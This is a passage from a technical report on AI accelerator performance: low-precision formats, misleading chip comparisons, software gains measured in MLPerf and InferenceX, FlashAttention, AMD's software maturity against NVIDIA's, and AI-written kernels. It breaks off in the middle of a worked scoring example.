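Almost none of the threefold gain could come from the peak rate, and part of the gain depends on software. Spreading experts over 72 chips requires efficient software, which was still improving. On the same benchmark, the GB200's maximum throughput had risen by 20 percent in little over a month, probably because of better kernels for this purpose. In the terms of the two-by-two table, the larger group of chips interacts strongly with the software that uses it.

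### Shorter number formats

Older chips can't match the peak FP4 rate of a chip with FP4 circuits, but that rate is useful only if the model still works with four-bit numbers. A four-bit number can take at most 16 values, so most parameters have to be rounded heavily.

NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, reduces the error by giving every block of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which stretches the few available values over the range the block needs. The scale factor takes eight bits, or half a bit per number, so each number effectively uses 4.5 bits. NVIDIA therefore says that FP8 needs about 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4 (8 ÷ 4.5), rather than twice as much. It also claims that accuracy is often within about 1 percent of FP8.

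Outliers make rounding difficult. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, some intermediate values are around 100 times as large as typical ones. If a scale factor has to fit such a value, the ordinary numbers in the same block round to zero in a four-bit format. Among the recipes that deal with this, LLM.int8() calculates the outliers separately in a longer format, and SmoothQuant rescales the numbers so that the parameters absorb part of the range. NVIDIA engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) note that some layers also tolerate rounding less well than others, so a recipe may keep those layers in a longer format.

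These recipes are for inference. Training needs its own, because the model has to keep learning from rounded numbers. When NVIDIA announced the GB200 in 2024, Patel and Nishball still described FP4 training as an unsolved engineering problem. Until engineers had a working recipe, the FP4 rate on the specification added nothing to training speed, so a training forecast had to use the FP8 or BF16 rate.

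Older chips can also gain from shorter formats. An H100 has no FP4 circuits, but it can store parameters in four bits and convert them to FP8 after reading them. This saves memory bandwidth, which limits text generation for small groups of users, and only the faster arithmetic requires the new chip. In FP4, the GB200 needs 1,250 operations per byte to reach its dense peak rate and the GB300 needs 1,875, so the GB300's additional arithmetic mainly helps with compute-heavy work such as reading long prompts.

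### Common errors in comparing chips

Advertised gains often compare a shorter number format on the new chip with a longer one on the old. NVIDIA says the GB300's chip has 7.5 times the performance of the H100, but this compares FP4 on the new chip with FP8 on the H100. With FP8 on both, the ratio is 2.5. Measured speedups can also mix formats. Patel and colleagues found that the GB300 was up to 100 times as fast as the H100 when the GB300 used FP4 and the H100 used FP8, and up to 65 times as fast when both used FP8.

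Even 65 is far above any ratio in the specifications. It is a maximum, and such ratios can become extremely large near the old system's top speed per user, where it can serve only a few users at once. NVIDIA's claim that the GB200 is 30 times as fast as its predecessors has a similar problem. Patel and Nishball criticised the 2024 version for using FP4 only on the GB200 and for dividing the model over 64 H200s in the least favourable way. Two years later, Patel and colleagues measured an advantage of up to 55 times over the H100 at 75 tokens per second per user, and concluded that NVIDIA had promised too little. A buyer who serves users at a different speed could see a much smaller gain, so the useful ratio is the one at the buyer's own speed.

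Comparisons can also mislead when the unit is not a single chip. NVIDIA lists the GB200 both as a cabinet of 72 chips and as a "superchip" of two. Comparing the superchip's FP8 rate with that of one H100 gives a ratio of 5.1, twice the ratio for a single chip. Even a single Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of silicon, which together have about twice the area of an H100. Patel and Nishball calculated that the B200 improved 16-bit arithmetic per unit of area by only 14 percent, so most of the gain in peak rate came from using more silicon.

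The gains are even smaller per watt. The GB200's peak BF16 rate is 2.5 times the H100's, but only about 1.5 times as high per watt of maximum chip power. In the training study, the H100 delivered 2.2 times the A100's throughput, or 1.2 times as much per watt.

A higher price can cancel a new chip's performance gain. Patel and Singh give rough prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 and $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. At the midpoints, an H100 costs 2.2 times as much, which matches its delivered advantage in the training study. Bandwidth limits the gain in text generation to about 1.6 times, so the A100 would produce more tokens for the same purchase price. These prices change quickly and leave out servers and electricity, but Patel and Nishball also found in 2024, using total cost of ownership, that the A100 was better value than the H100 for inference.

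## Measuring software gains on a chip that has not changed

Because a chip's specification stays the same after release, any later speedup on the same job comes from software or from people who have learned to set the chip up better. A same-hardware comparison measures this gain by running a job on one type of chip with software from two different dates. Few operators keep old installations, so most published comparisons use results from two rounds of MLPerf.

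### Pairing two MLPerf results

An MLPerf training test runs until the model reaches a target quality, so a shortcut that makes each training step faster but less effective gains nothing if the system then needs more steps. Entrants in the closed division must also use prescribed hyperparameters (settings such as the number of text samples the model processes between updates).

insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the tests as open-source and peer-reviewed. Companies also publish results that haven't been through the review. Around the time of the June 2025 round, NVIDIA reported that eight GB200 chips could now adapt the model Llama 2 70B to a new task in 10.34 minutes, compared with 11.14 in its reviewed entry. That is a gain of 8 percent from software that missed the deadline. NVIDIA (2026) again reported faster unverified runs after the first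 training round with its Rubin chips.

The first comparison between MLPerf rounds, in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson et al., 2020), covered the fastest 16-chip entries in rounds v0.5 and v0.6, which were about six months apart. The v0.6 entries were on average 1.3 times as fast, even though the organisers had raised some of the quality targets.

To make such a comparison, an evaluator picks two closed-division entries with the same model, quality target, chip and number of chips, and divides the old time by the new one. The number of chips is easy to overlook. In November 2025, NVIDIA announced that its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, had trained Llama 3.1 405B in 10 minutes. This was 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell entry of the previous round, but the new entry used 5,120 chips and the old one used 2,496. A second new entry, with 2,560 chips, took 18.79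 minutes, which NVIDIA calculates as 42 percent more performance per chip than the old entry. The 2.7-fold speedup is therefore a factor of about 1.4 from software multiplied by a factor of about 1.9 from additional chips.

Power limits can distort a comparison too. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, adapted NVIDIA's code for the Llama 2 test to run on GH200 chips. It reports in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* that the job took 30 to 35 percent longer than on the same number of H200s, which are of the same generation. The GH200s drew about 510 watts and the H200s about 700, and KRAI thinks this explains most of the difference in time.

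The best comparisons also use two results from the same company. The 9 percent gain that Lambda reported for its B200 server is measured against an earlier Lenovo entry, so it may include differences between the two companies' tuning. Comparisons of DeepSeek-V3 training times have the same problem. CoreWeave trained the model on 8,192 GB300s in 2.02 minutes in the June 2026 round, and Hardwareluxx lists a time of 1.53 minutes for the same number of chips in the next round. This 1.3-fold speedup is a reasonable estimate of five months of software progress, but differences in networking could explain part of it.

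### How software makes a chip faster

Software can reduce the time a chip's arithmetic circuits spend waiting for memory, other chips and the server's main processor, but it can't speed up the circuits themselves.

Fused kernels reduce the wait for memory. In the earlier training example, an H100 needs at least 278 microseconds to process 8,192 tokens through a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 parameters. Suppose the model then adds a constant to every number in the 67 MB output and replaces negative results with zero. If each operation has its own kernel, each kernel reads the whole output from memory and writes it back. Together they move 268 MB, which takes 80 microseconds at the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. A fused kernel applies both operations while the numbers are still next to the arithmetic circuits, before it first writes them to memory. This removes almost all of the 80 microseconds,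 so this part of the job runs up to 1.29 times as fast with the same result.

Running communication and arithmetic at the same time reduces how long a chip waits for other chips. The earlier training step, with 90 milliseconds of arithmetic and 60 of communication, would take 150 milliseconds with no overlap and 90 with full overlap. Full overlap is difficult because communication kernels occupy some of the circuits that the arithmetic needs. For the GB200's first training round, NVIDIA moved some transfers to copy engines, which are separate circuits that only move data. It also gave communication kernels priority when they compete with arithmetic.

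The third wait is for the CPU, the server's main processor, which issues each kernel to the AI chip. If the CPU takes 8 microseconds to issue a kernel and the chip takes 5 to run it, the chip is idle for 3 of every 8 microseconds, and a faster chip would be idle for longer. NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs feature reduces this wait by recording a sequence of kernels that the chip can then replay without the CPU issuing each one.

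Recording a mixture-of-experts model is harder, because the number of tokens each expert will receive isn't known until the model assigns them. The CPU used to wait for these counts before it issued the next kernels. For the June 2026 round, NVIDIA wrote kernels that read the counts directly from the chip's memory, so a single graph could cover the whole training step. Together with new fused kernels, this made training 93 percent faster for gpt-oss-20b but only a little over 8 percent faster for DeepSeek-V3. Gpt-oss-20b is much smaller, so its kernels probably finish sooner and CPU delays take up more of the total time.

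NVIDIA also credits better overlap with a gain of 8 percent on DeepSeek-V3, faster assignment of tokens to experts with 5 percent, and a more even division of layers between chips with 4 percent. The four gains multiply to 1.27, which matches the overall increase. In three months, NVIDIA raised the GB300's throughput on this model from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip.

The close match is partly luck, because NVIDIA gives no figure for another change it lists, the use of 8-bit numbers in attention. The gains also depend on each other. The overlap method placed a heavy load on the CPU and reached its full benefit only once the graph removed that load. If NVIDIA had measured the two changes in the other order, it would probably have credited less of the gain to overlap and more to the graph.

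### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

Attention kernels show how much of this work engineers have to repeat for each new chip. Attention calculates a score for each pair of tokens, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million scores. In a 16-bit format, the table takes 134 MB, and a model needs many of these tables. A simple program writes each table to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights and reads them again.

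Dao, Fu and colleagues avoided storing the full table of scores in *FlashAttention* (2022) by processing the scores in blocks small enough to stay on the chip. Each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the kernel can't compute the final weights until it has processed the whole row. Until then, it keeps the highest score so far, *m*, and the sum of exp(score − *m*). When a later block contains a higher score, *m′*, the kernel multiplies the old sum and the partial output by exp(*m* − *m′*) before adding the new block's terms. The result is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding.

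Later versions adapted the method to newer chips:

| Version | Chip | Share of peak 16-bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% |

FlashAttention-2 spread the work better over the A100's circuits, but it did poorly on the H100 because it made little use of that chip's ability to load data and multiply in the background while doing other work. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) redesigned the kernel in *FlashAttention-3* so that some parts of the program load data while others calculate, and the exponentials for one block run at the same time as the multiplications for another. This roughly doubled the speed of attention on the H100, which customers had been using for more than a year.

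On Blackwell, exponentials became the main problem. With a common model design, each attention score needs one exponential and 512 multiplications and additions. At its peak BF16 rate, the H100 can do the multiplications and additions for 1.9 trillion scores per second, and it can calculate 4.5 trillion exponentials per second. The GB200 can do the multiplications and additions for 4.9 trillion scores per second, but it can calculate only 5 trillion exponentials. On the GB200, the exponentials therefore take almost as long as the multiplications and additions, and the chip slows down when the two don't fully overlap.

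Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) address this bottleneck in *FlashAttention-4* by approximating some of the exponentials with the circuits for multiplication and addition. NVIDIA doubled the GB300's speed at exponentials, so the approximation is probably worth less on that chip. In the two-by-two table, the smaller gain would appear as an interaction factor below 1.

Even a large speedup in attention has a limited effect on the whole job. When NVIDIA switched attention from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training Llama 3.1 8B, the attention kernel became up to 1.3 times as fast, but the whole job sped up by only 5 percent. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the original running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*) times as fast. NVIDIA's two figures are consistent with attention taking about a fifth of the running time. In that case, doubling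 the speed of attention would make the job 11 percent faster.

### Are gains largest early and on new models?

Measured software gains on unchanged chips range from none to almost threefold. The measurements cover different lengths of time, so the last column of the table converts each gain to an average monthly rate.

| Chip and job | Period | Total gain | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, server test | 6 months | 2.77x | 18.5% |
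| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, offline test | 6 months | 1.68x | 9.0% |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, server test | 6 months | 1.52x | 7.2% |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, offline test | 6 months | 1.21x | 3.2% |
| B200, Llama 3.1 8B, inference | 6 months | up to 1.09x | 1.4% |
| H200, DeepSeek-R1, inference | 4 months | none | 0% |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3, training | 3 months | 1.27x | 8.3% |
| GB200, Llama 3.1 405B, training | 5 months | 1.42x | 7.3% |
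| H100, GPT-3, training in BF16 | 12 months | 1.59x | 3.9% |
| H100, GPT-3, training in FP8 | 12 months | 1.34x | 2.5% |

The first four rows, from NVIDIA, are the best evidence that newer models gain more, because they cover the same chip and dates. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than the older Llama 3.1 405B in both tests. Both models gained more in the server test, in which requests arrive over time and the system must answer them within time limits. In the offline test, all requests are available from the start, so better scheduling helps less.

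DeepSeek-R1 was also new to MLPerf, but that can't fully explain its gain, because Llama 3.1 8B joined in the same round and gained at most 9 percent on Lambda's server. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a single chip, so there is no communication between chips to improve, and its conventional design lets it use kernels that engineers had already tuned for similar models. DeepSeek-R1 has to run on many chips, and the software for spreading its experts over them was still new.

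The evidence is mixed on whether a chip's age affects how much it gains from new software. Patel and colleagues found no change on the H200 over four months of their InferenceX benchmark, while the newer B200's throughput doubled at some speeds per user over a similar period. They explain that the H200's software was excellent from the start and already came close to the theoretical limit for this job. But this result applies to TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own program for running models. When they ran gpt-oss-120b with vLLM, an open-source alternative, newer versions of vLLM brought steady gains on both older and newer chips.

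The H100's largest measured gain also came late. Patel and Nishball began their series of GPT-3 measurements in January 2024, at least eight months after companies started installing the chip in large numbers. GPT-3 dates from 2020. They attribute the improvement partly to fused kernels and partly to communication routines that occupy fewer of the chip's circuits. Performance on Llama 3 8B rose only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

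The amount of waste left in a job predicts its gains better than the age of the chip or the model. New chips and models usually have more waste, especially if the job runs on many chips, but an old job can also have plenty. The table probably overrepresents large gains, because companies like to publish their best results. Hardwareluxx reports training gains on unchanged hardware of 20 to 85 percent for NVIDIA in the November 2026 round, and about 20 percent for its competitor AMD. Inference gains also continued, with HardverFokusz, a Hungarian hardware site, reporting up to 1.6 times for NVIDIA between the two inference rounds of 2026.

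### Splitting a 4.2-fold gain

Same-hardware comparisons can split the gain from one generation of chips to the next into hardware and software parts. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 is 4.2 times as fast as the H100 at training Llama 3.1 405B, and gives two intermediate results for the GB200. All four results come from systems with 512 chips.

| System | Speed relative to H100 | Gain over previous row | Share of total (logarithmic) |
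|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 1.0 | | |
| GB200, launch software, FP8 | 2.2 | 2.2x | 55% |
| GB200, next round, FP4 | 3.2 | 1.45x | 26% |
| GB300, same round, FP4 | 4.2 | 1.31x | 19% |

The first step compares a time of 269.12 minutes on the H100 with 121.09 minutes on the GB200, a 2.2-fold speedup. The H100 is an older chip with mature software, while the GB200 is a new chip with early software, so the comparison probably understates the gain from hardware. The speedup is still close to the 2.5-fold difference between the two chips' peak FP8 rates.

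NVIDIA usually gives the second step as 1.4 times, based on a 42 percent gain between entries with 2,496 and 2,560 chips. The 1.45 in the table is calculated from NVIDIA's rounded results for 512 chips. The two estimates are close, but software gains can differ between cluster sizes, so the 42 percent figure strictly shouldn't be used in a calculation for 512 chips.

Much of this second step depended on a recipe for training with four-bit numbers, which engineers did not have when NVIDIA announced the GB200 in 2024. NVIDIA used its NVFP4 format for most of the training and switched to FP8 for the last few steps to recover accuracy, a technique it calls "healing". The GB200's peak rate is twice as high in FP4 as in FP8, but the job became only 1.4 times as fast. If FP4 had been the only change and had doubled the speed of every operation it applied to, those operations would have taken about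 60 percent of the original time. NVIDIA also made general software improvements but does not report their effect separately, so the recipe's own contribution is unknown.

The software and hardware gains depend on each other, so the total can't be split into 26 percent from software and 74 percent from hardware. The recipe needs the GB200's FP4 circuits, so an H100 owner couldn't have got the 1.45-times gain from the same software. The GB300's 1.31-times gain also depends on the recipe. The GB300 has the same peak FP8 rate as the GB200, so with the previous round's FP8 software its lead would probably have been smaller, and would have come mainly from its larger memory and faster exponentials. A full split would need results for the H100 with the newer software and for the GB300 with the older software, and NVIDIA's comparison includes neither.

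Newer software made the GB200 much better value for customers who rent chips. NVIDIA estimates that the GB200 with this software delivers 1.9 times as much training per dollar as the H100. Since it is 3.2 times as fast, this implies that it rents for about 1.7 times as much. At that price, the GB200 with its launch software would have delivered only 1.3 times as much training per dollar as the H100.

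### How much gain is left

Dividing 1 by a job's utilisation (MFU) gives the upper limit on further software gains in training. For GPT-3 on the H100, this limit fell from 2.9 times in January 2024 to 1.85 times in December because of a 1.59-times gain from software.

The practical limit is lower. FlashAttention-3 does one operation and has been tuned by experts, yet it reaches only 75 percent of the H100's peak. If the whole GPT-3 job could reach 75 percent, the remaining gain would be about 1.4 times.

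The GB300 may have more room for software gains on DeepSeek-V3. If most of the arithmetic was in FP8, with a peak rate of 5,000 trillion operations per second, the three months of tuning raised utilisation from 26 to 33 percent. Further tuning could then at most roughly triple the speed.

A shorter number format raises the limit by raising the chip's peak rate. In Patel and Nishball's tests, the H100 delivered 782 trillion operations per second in FP8, which is 39.5 percent of its FP8 peak. That was 1.46 times its rate in BF16, where it reached 54 percent of its peak. Further tuning could raise the FP8 rate by a factor of up to 2.5, a larger possible gain than in BF16.

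A change to the training algorithm can go past the limit because it reduces the arithmetic the job needs. In the MLCommons collection, the server maker HPE describes training Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 cabinet. With its starting settings, the job took 475 minutes. HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up, the initial phase when the model learns in smaller steps. It then reached 50 minutes by also updating the model after fewer samples. These runs were in MLPerf's open division, which allows such changes. The tenfold gain mostly reflects how badly the starting settings suited a small cluster, so it isn't a reasonable forecast for a job that experts have already tuned.

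For inference, utilisation can overstate how much speed software could still add. An H100 running Llama 2 7B for one user at the memory-bound limit of 250 tokens per second has a utilisation of only about 0.3 percent. Dividing 1 by this figure suggests a possible gain of about 300 times, but the memory is already working at full speed. Only a change that produces more tokens each time the chip reads the model from memory, such as predicting several at once, can raise the limit.

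### Tuning for the test

Vendors know the MLPerf models in advance and can spend months tuning their software for them, so a gain on the test may not carry over to other work. They also choose which tests to enter and which results to advertise. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each emphasised different models and system sizes in the April 2026 inference round. Intel's software gain on an unchanged chip was up to 1.18 times, far below NVIDIA's best.

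Much of the tuning reaches other users. NVIDIA says the improvements behind the DeepSeek-V3 result are part of its general libraries, so anyone who trains a similar model can use them. Number formats are a greater concern. NVIDIA moved one of DeepSeek-V3's last calculations to an 8-bit format and found no effect on the benchmark's stability. But an MLPerf run on a large cluster lasts minutes, and small rounding errors have far more time to cause trouble in a commercial training run, which can last months.

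InferenceX offers a partly independent check. Patel and colleagues publish the code and run the benchmark continuously, so vendors can't time their work for a single deadline. The B200's throughput doubled at some speeds, which confirms that large software gains are possible. The benchmark also recorded the H200's lack of progress, which a vendor would have had little reason to announce. However, NVIDIA and AMD supplied chips for the tests, and their engineers helped tune them. The researchers also keep updating the configurations, so the gains include some practitioner learning as well as better software.

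Results from real training runs are rarer, and one suggests that ordinary users get less out of their chips than benchmarks indicate. Meta reported 41 percent utilisation when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Patel and Nishball measured about 54 percent for the same model and number format on up to 2,304 H100s, using NVIDIA's scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster. Meta's cluster was much larger and its software older, which probably explains part of the gap. An operator at 41 percent could train up to 1.3 times as fast by reaching 54 percent, even if NVIDIA never improved its software again.

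## Judging a chip whose software is still immature

Someone whose H100s reach 41 percent of their peak rate knows from other people's tests that they can reach 54 percent. With a newer chip, or one from a company with less experience in AI software, nobody may know yet how fast it can run. If such a chip does badly in a test, it may be unsuited to the job, or its software may be slowing it down. Buyers need to know which, because only the software can be improved after the purchase.

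One way to estimate how much performance is wasted by immature software is to compare the chip with a rival that has a similar specification and more mature software. AMD and NVIDIA are a useful pair because both sell GPUs for the same jobs and outside testers have compared them repeatedly.

### AMD's MI300X in 2024

AMD's MI300X, launched in late 2023, had 1.3 times the H100's peak BF16 rate, 1.6 times its memory bandwidth and 2.4 times its memory capacity. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) tested the two chips for five months for *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* and found that the MI300X trained models more slowly than the H100 with AMD's public software.

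One of their tests timed the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic. The table sizes came from Meta's training of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Rates are in trillions of operations per second:

| | Peak rate | Delivered | Delivered ÷ peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 720 | 73% |
| MI300X, BF16 | 1,307 | 620 | 47% |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |
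| MI300X, FP8 | 2,614 | 990 | 38% |

We assume the MI300X's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 rate, which fits the 30 percent advantage over the H100 that SemiAnalysis gave when the MI300X launched.

The MI300X was 14 percent slower than the H100 in BF16 and 22 percent slower in FP8. If it had reached 73 percent of its peak in BF16, as the H100 did, it would have been 1.5 times as fast as it was and 1.3 times as fast as the H100. Better software could still bring that whole gain if software were the only reason the MI300X reached a smaller share of its peak than the H100.

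### Why the ratio mixes software with design

Some of the difference may come from the chip's design. An MI300X can in theory send data to the other chips in its server at up to 448 GB/s, almost the same as the H100's 450. But AMD connects each pair of chips with a separate 64 GB/s link, so a chip reaches full speed only when it sends to all seven others at once. NVIDIA connects its chips through switches, so any two can use the full 450 GB/s. If engineers split a model's layers between two chips, the H100s can exchange data seven times as fast. Software can avoid such layouts but can't raise the 64 GB/s limit between two AMD chips.

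The ratio also depends on which of the chip's specifications is used to calculate it. For memory-bound jobs, such as generating text for a few users, memory bandwidth is a better basis than the peak arithmetic rate.

The speed difference between two chips, even from the same company, can be smaller or larger than their specifications predict. In their February 2026 InferenceX tests, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's chip, was only 1.1 times as fast as the earlier Blackwell in FP4, despite its higher peak rate. In FP8, where the peak rates are equal, it was up to 1.5 times as fast. They suspect that Blackwell Ultra's software was unfinished, which could explain the small FP4 gain but not the larger FP8 gain. The chip's larger memory may have helped in FP8.

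Testing two software versions on the same chip gives firmer evidence. In December 2024, AMD gave Patel and colleagues an experimental build of its software. The MI300X was slower than the H100 at training Llama 3 8B in BF16 with the public version, but faster with the experimental build. The software had therefore caused the deficit.

On another model, Mistral 7B, the MI300X was slightly slower than the H100 even with the experimental build. Mistral uses a less common form of attention, and PyTorch's tool for such variants didn't yet fully work on AMD chips. Software therefore probably caused the remaining gap too, but the test can't prove it.

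### From expert builds to public libraries

The MI300X's 47 percent already includes a lot of expert help. An AMD principal engineer wrote about 60 commands to assemble the software for the tests, and they took around five hours to run. NVIDIA's users could install a finished package with one command. AMD's users also had to change settings by hand and let the system search for the fastest kernels. That search took an hour or two and had to be repeated after even minor code changes.

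Ordinary users could easily have blamed the chip for this kind of software problem. AMD had two libraries for multiplying matrices, and for a couple of months in 2024 the PyTorch command that most people use called the slower one. AMD fixed the problem after Patel and colleagues reported it.

They expected the public release to match the experimental build's performance in one to two quarters, when customers would also be able to buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A buyer who counts on future software should therefore compare the chip's expected performance with that of the rivals that will be on sale by then.

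*AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reports that AMD worked faster after the article appeared. But there was still a delay in February 2026, when Patel and colleagues had to run gpt-oss-120b on AMD's newer MI355X with a modified copy of vLLM from September 2025 because the current official version crashed. The official version worked on the older MI325X, but it seemed to lack some of the improvements in AMD's own copy.

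Part of the delay comes after the code is written. The vLLM project tests proposed changes automatically, but at that time it had no MI355X to test them on. AMD also had too few engineers with the standing to review changes to vLLM, so its improvements waited longer than NVIDIA's.

### The MI355X catches up on some jobs

With the serving program SGLang, the MI355X's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 almost doubled between December 2025 and January 2026, while that of NVIDIA's B200 improved only slightly. In FP8, the two chips were about equal when both used SGLang and split serving, in which separate chips process the prompts and generate the answers, but the B200 was faster with NVIDIA's own program, TensorRT-LLM.

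AMD fell well behind when engineers combined FP4, split serving and expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many chips. Each technique worked reasonably well alone, so the interaction factor was below 1. Calculations by SemiAnalysis and AMD indicated that the combination should beat a single server, but it did worse at higher speeds per user. Patel and colleagues blame unoptimised kernels and communication routines. If they are right, AMD can recover the loss by improving its software. Until it does, tests of single techniques overstate the chip's performance for leading laboratories, which use all three together.

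AMD's results in training looked better. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues at AMD, 2026) reports that eight MI355Xs came within about 5 percent of eight B200s on two Llama tests. The MI355X's scores had improved by 19 and 13 percent in seven months, partly because AMD switched from FP8 to a four-bit format.

These are reviewed results on well-known models that fit in one server, and AMD had prepared kernel settings for every matrix size in those models. A customer with an unusual model wouldn't have those settings. AMD also submitted results for multi-server systems for the first time, with up to 512 chips, but only on an image model.

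New models can undo much of this progress for a while. DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, and a day later an MI355X ran it at 20.4 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports 2,256 tokens per second 26 days after the release, about 110 times as many. The increase was that large mostly because the first version of the code was so poor. The faster code was on a side branch of SGLang, so users of the standard version didn't get it automatically.

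By August, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM in performance per dollar on an updated version of the model. The test replayed real coding sessions and measured the time to a complete answer. On 21 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, new vLLM code from NVIDIA and the company Inferact put the B200 ahead without any change to either chip. The B200 with SGLang had been ahead all along, so the earlier tie also depended on the choice of software.

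AMD's own serving program, ATOM, gives better results. AMD says that with ATOM, the MI355X matches or beats the B200 and B300 in throughput at most speeds per user, but its figures came from a benchmark entry that the InferenceX project hadn't yet accepted. SemiAnalysis found that the MI355X with ATOM beat the B200 with vLLM on time to a complete answer, but not the B300 or the B200 with SGLang. Most laboratories don't want to use ATOM in production, according to SemiAnalysis, so the results with vLLM or SGLang are the relevant ones for them.

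Tests on another model compare the MI355X with the GB200:

| Tokens per second per user | GB200, tokens per second per chip | MI355X, tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 17,241 | 10,725 | 1.6 |
| 198 | 13,699 | 3,867 | 3.5 |
| 252 | 9,830 | 3,090 | 3.2 |

These numbers, from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B*, reflect system size as well as AMD's software, because the GB200 links 72 chips and the MI355X isn't part of a cabinet-sized system. Comparing the MI355X with the B200 is therefore a better way to judge AMD's software, though the GB200 comparison is more useful for deciding what to buy.

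### Chips with a different design

The comparison is harder for chips that work differently from GPUs. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight types of AI chip. Running Llama 3.1 8B with few requests at a time, Cerebras took 23 percent as long per token as the H100, Groq 30 percent and SambaNova 49 percent. The researchers attribute most of these gaps to hardware.

Groq's result shows how misleading the ratio to peak arithmetic can be. A Groq chip has a listed peak rate of 188 trillion operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's dense BF16 rate. It generates text quickly because it keeps the model in on-chip memory, which has 24 times the bandwidth of the H100's memory. Each chip holds only 0.23 GB, so Llama 3.1 8B needs about 70 chips in a 16-bit format. If we divided Groq's speed by its peak rate, we would credit its software with an advantage that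 comes from the memory design and the number of chips.

To check the effect of software, Golden and colleagues tested 13 versions of Groq's software over six months and found no significant change in speed. They also switched off optimisations on the H100, which made it up to 2.14 times slower, a difference about as large as SambaNova's lead over the H100. Groq's constant speed doesn't prove that its software is mature, since its engineers may not have worked on the model used in the test.

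Groq's software was hard to use. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of work with the company, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would run. The 30 percent figure comes from Groq's online service, where the company handles this work. Customers who rent that service can expect similar speeds, but those who buy the racks can't count on them.

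### Huawei's Ascend chips

The evidence on Huawei's Ascend chips is weaker. Programmers use them through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. In *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Huawei write that new models and number formats require more kernels than people can write by hand. Huawei sells the chips, so this admission is fairly credible, but the paper doesn't compare Ascend's speed with that of other chips.

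A personal blog post, *DeepSeek V4* by zerofuturetech, says that in DeepSeek's tests a new method of expert parallelism made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips. The post treats this as proof of equal performance, but a similar speedup doesn't show that the chips are equally fast. If one chip goes from 100 to 160 tokens per second and another from 300 to 480, both become 1.6 times as fast, but the second is still three times as fast as the first.

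The post is also weak evidence about training. According to the post, DeepSeek's paper doesn't state which chips the company used to train V4. The post's suggestion that they were NVIDIA's is a guess based on CUDA being more mature. This doesn't show whether DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Ascend, or how well any attempt went. Without a measured training speed and the matching peak rate, we can't calculate Ascend's delivered-to-specified ratio.

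### Can AI-written kernels shorten the delay?

If a lack of kernels holds a chip back, AI systems that write them could help it catch up. Golden and colleagues expect language models to produce kernels in a fraction of the time that engineers need, but they didn't test this.

Gao and colleagues summarise several attempts on Ascend. With additional training, AscendKernelGen produced at least one kernel that compiled in ten attempts on 95.5 percent of medium-difficulty tasks, up from 0, though a kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers. EvoKernel raised the share of correct kernels from 11 to 83 percent on a different set of tasks. AscendOptimizer made 127 existing operations 1.19 times as fast on average. These are the developers' own results, and CANN Bench, which should allow a fair comparison, doesn't yet report scores for any AI system.

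The figures suggest that AI can already write many usable kernels for a less common chip. They don't show that users get faster software sooner, because none of them measures how long code takes to reach a public library. If it took six months, two for writing the kernels and four for testing and review, an AI system that wrote them instantly would still leave a delay of four months, and possibly more if reviewers had much more code to check. For AMD, more test machines and reviewers might help as much as faster programming. NVIDIA can use AI-written kernels too, so they won't necessarily narrow the gap between the companies.

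### Measuring against the hardware limit

Most results for AI-written kernels are reported as speedups over existing software, which keeps improving. Gao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that is twice as fast as last quarter's library but only 1.4 times as fast as the new one. The kernel is the same in both comparisons, so its score shouldn't change.

CANN Bench therefore calculates a hardware limit for each task. An Ascend chip has six kinds of unit that can work at the same time, some for arithmetic and others for moving data. For each way of organising the job, the benchmark works out how long each unit would need at its peak rate. The slowest unit sets the time for that arrangement, and the limit is the time of the best arrangement. This extends the roofline model from two constraints to six. The speed score is:

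score = (baseline − limit) ÷ ((new kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit))

All the terms are running times. A kernel that matches the existing software scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 40 microseconds and a new kernel takes 60. If the existing software then improves from 100 to 70 microseconds, the results change as follows:

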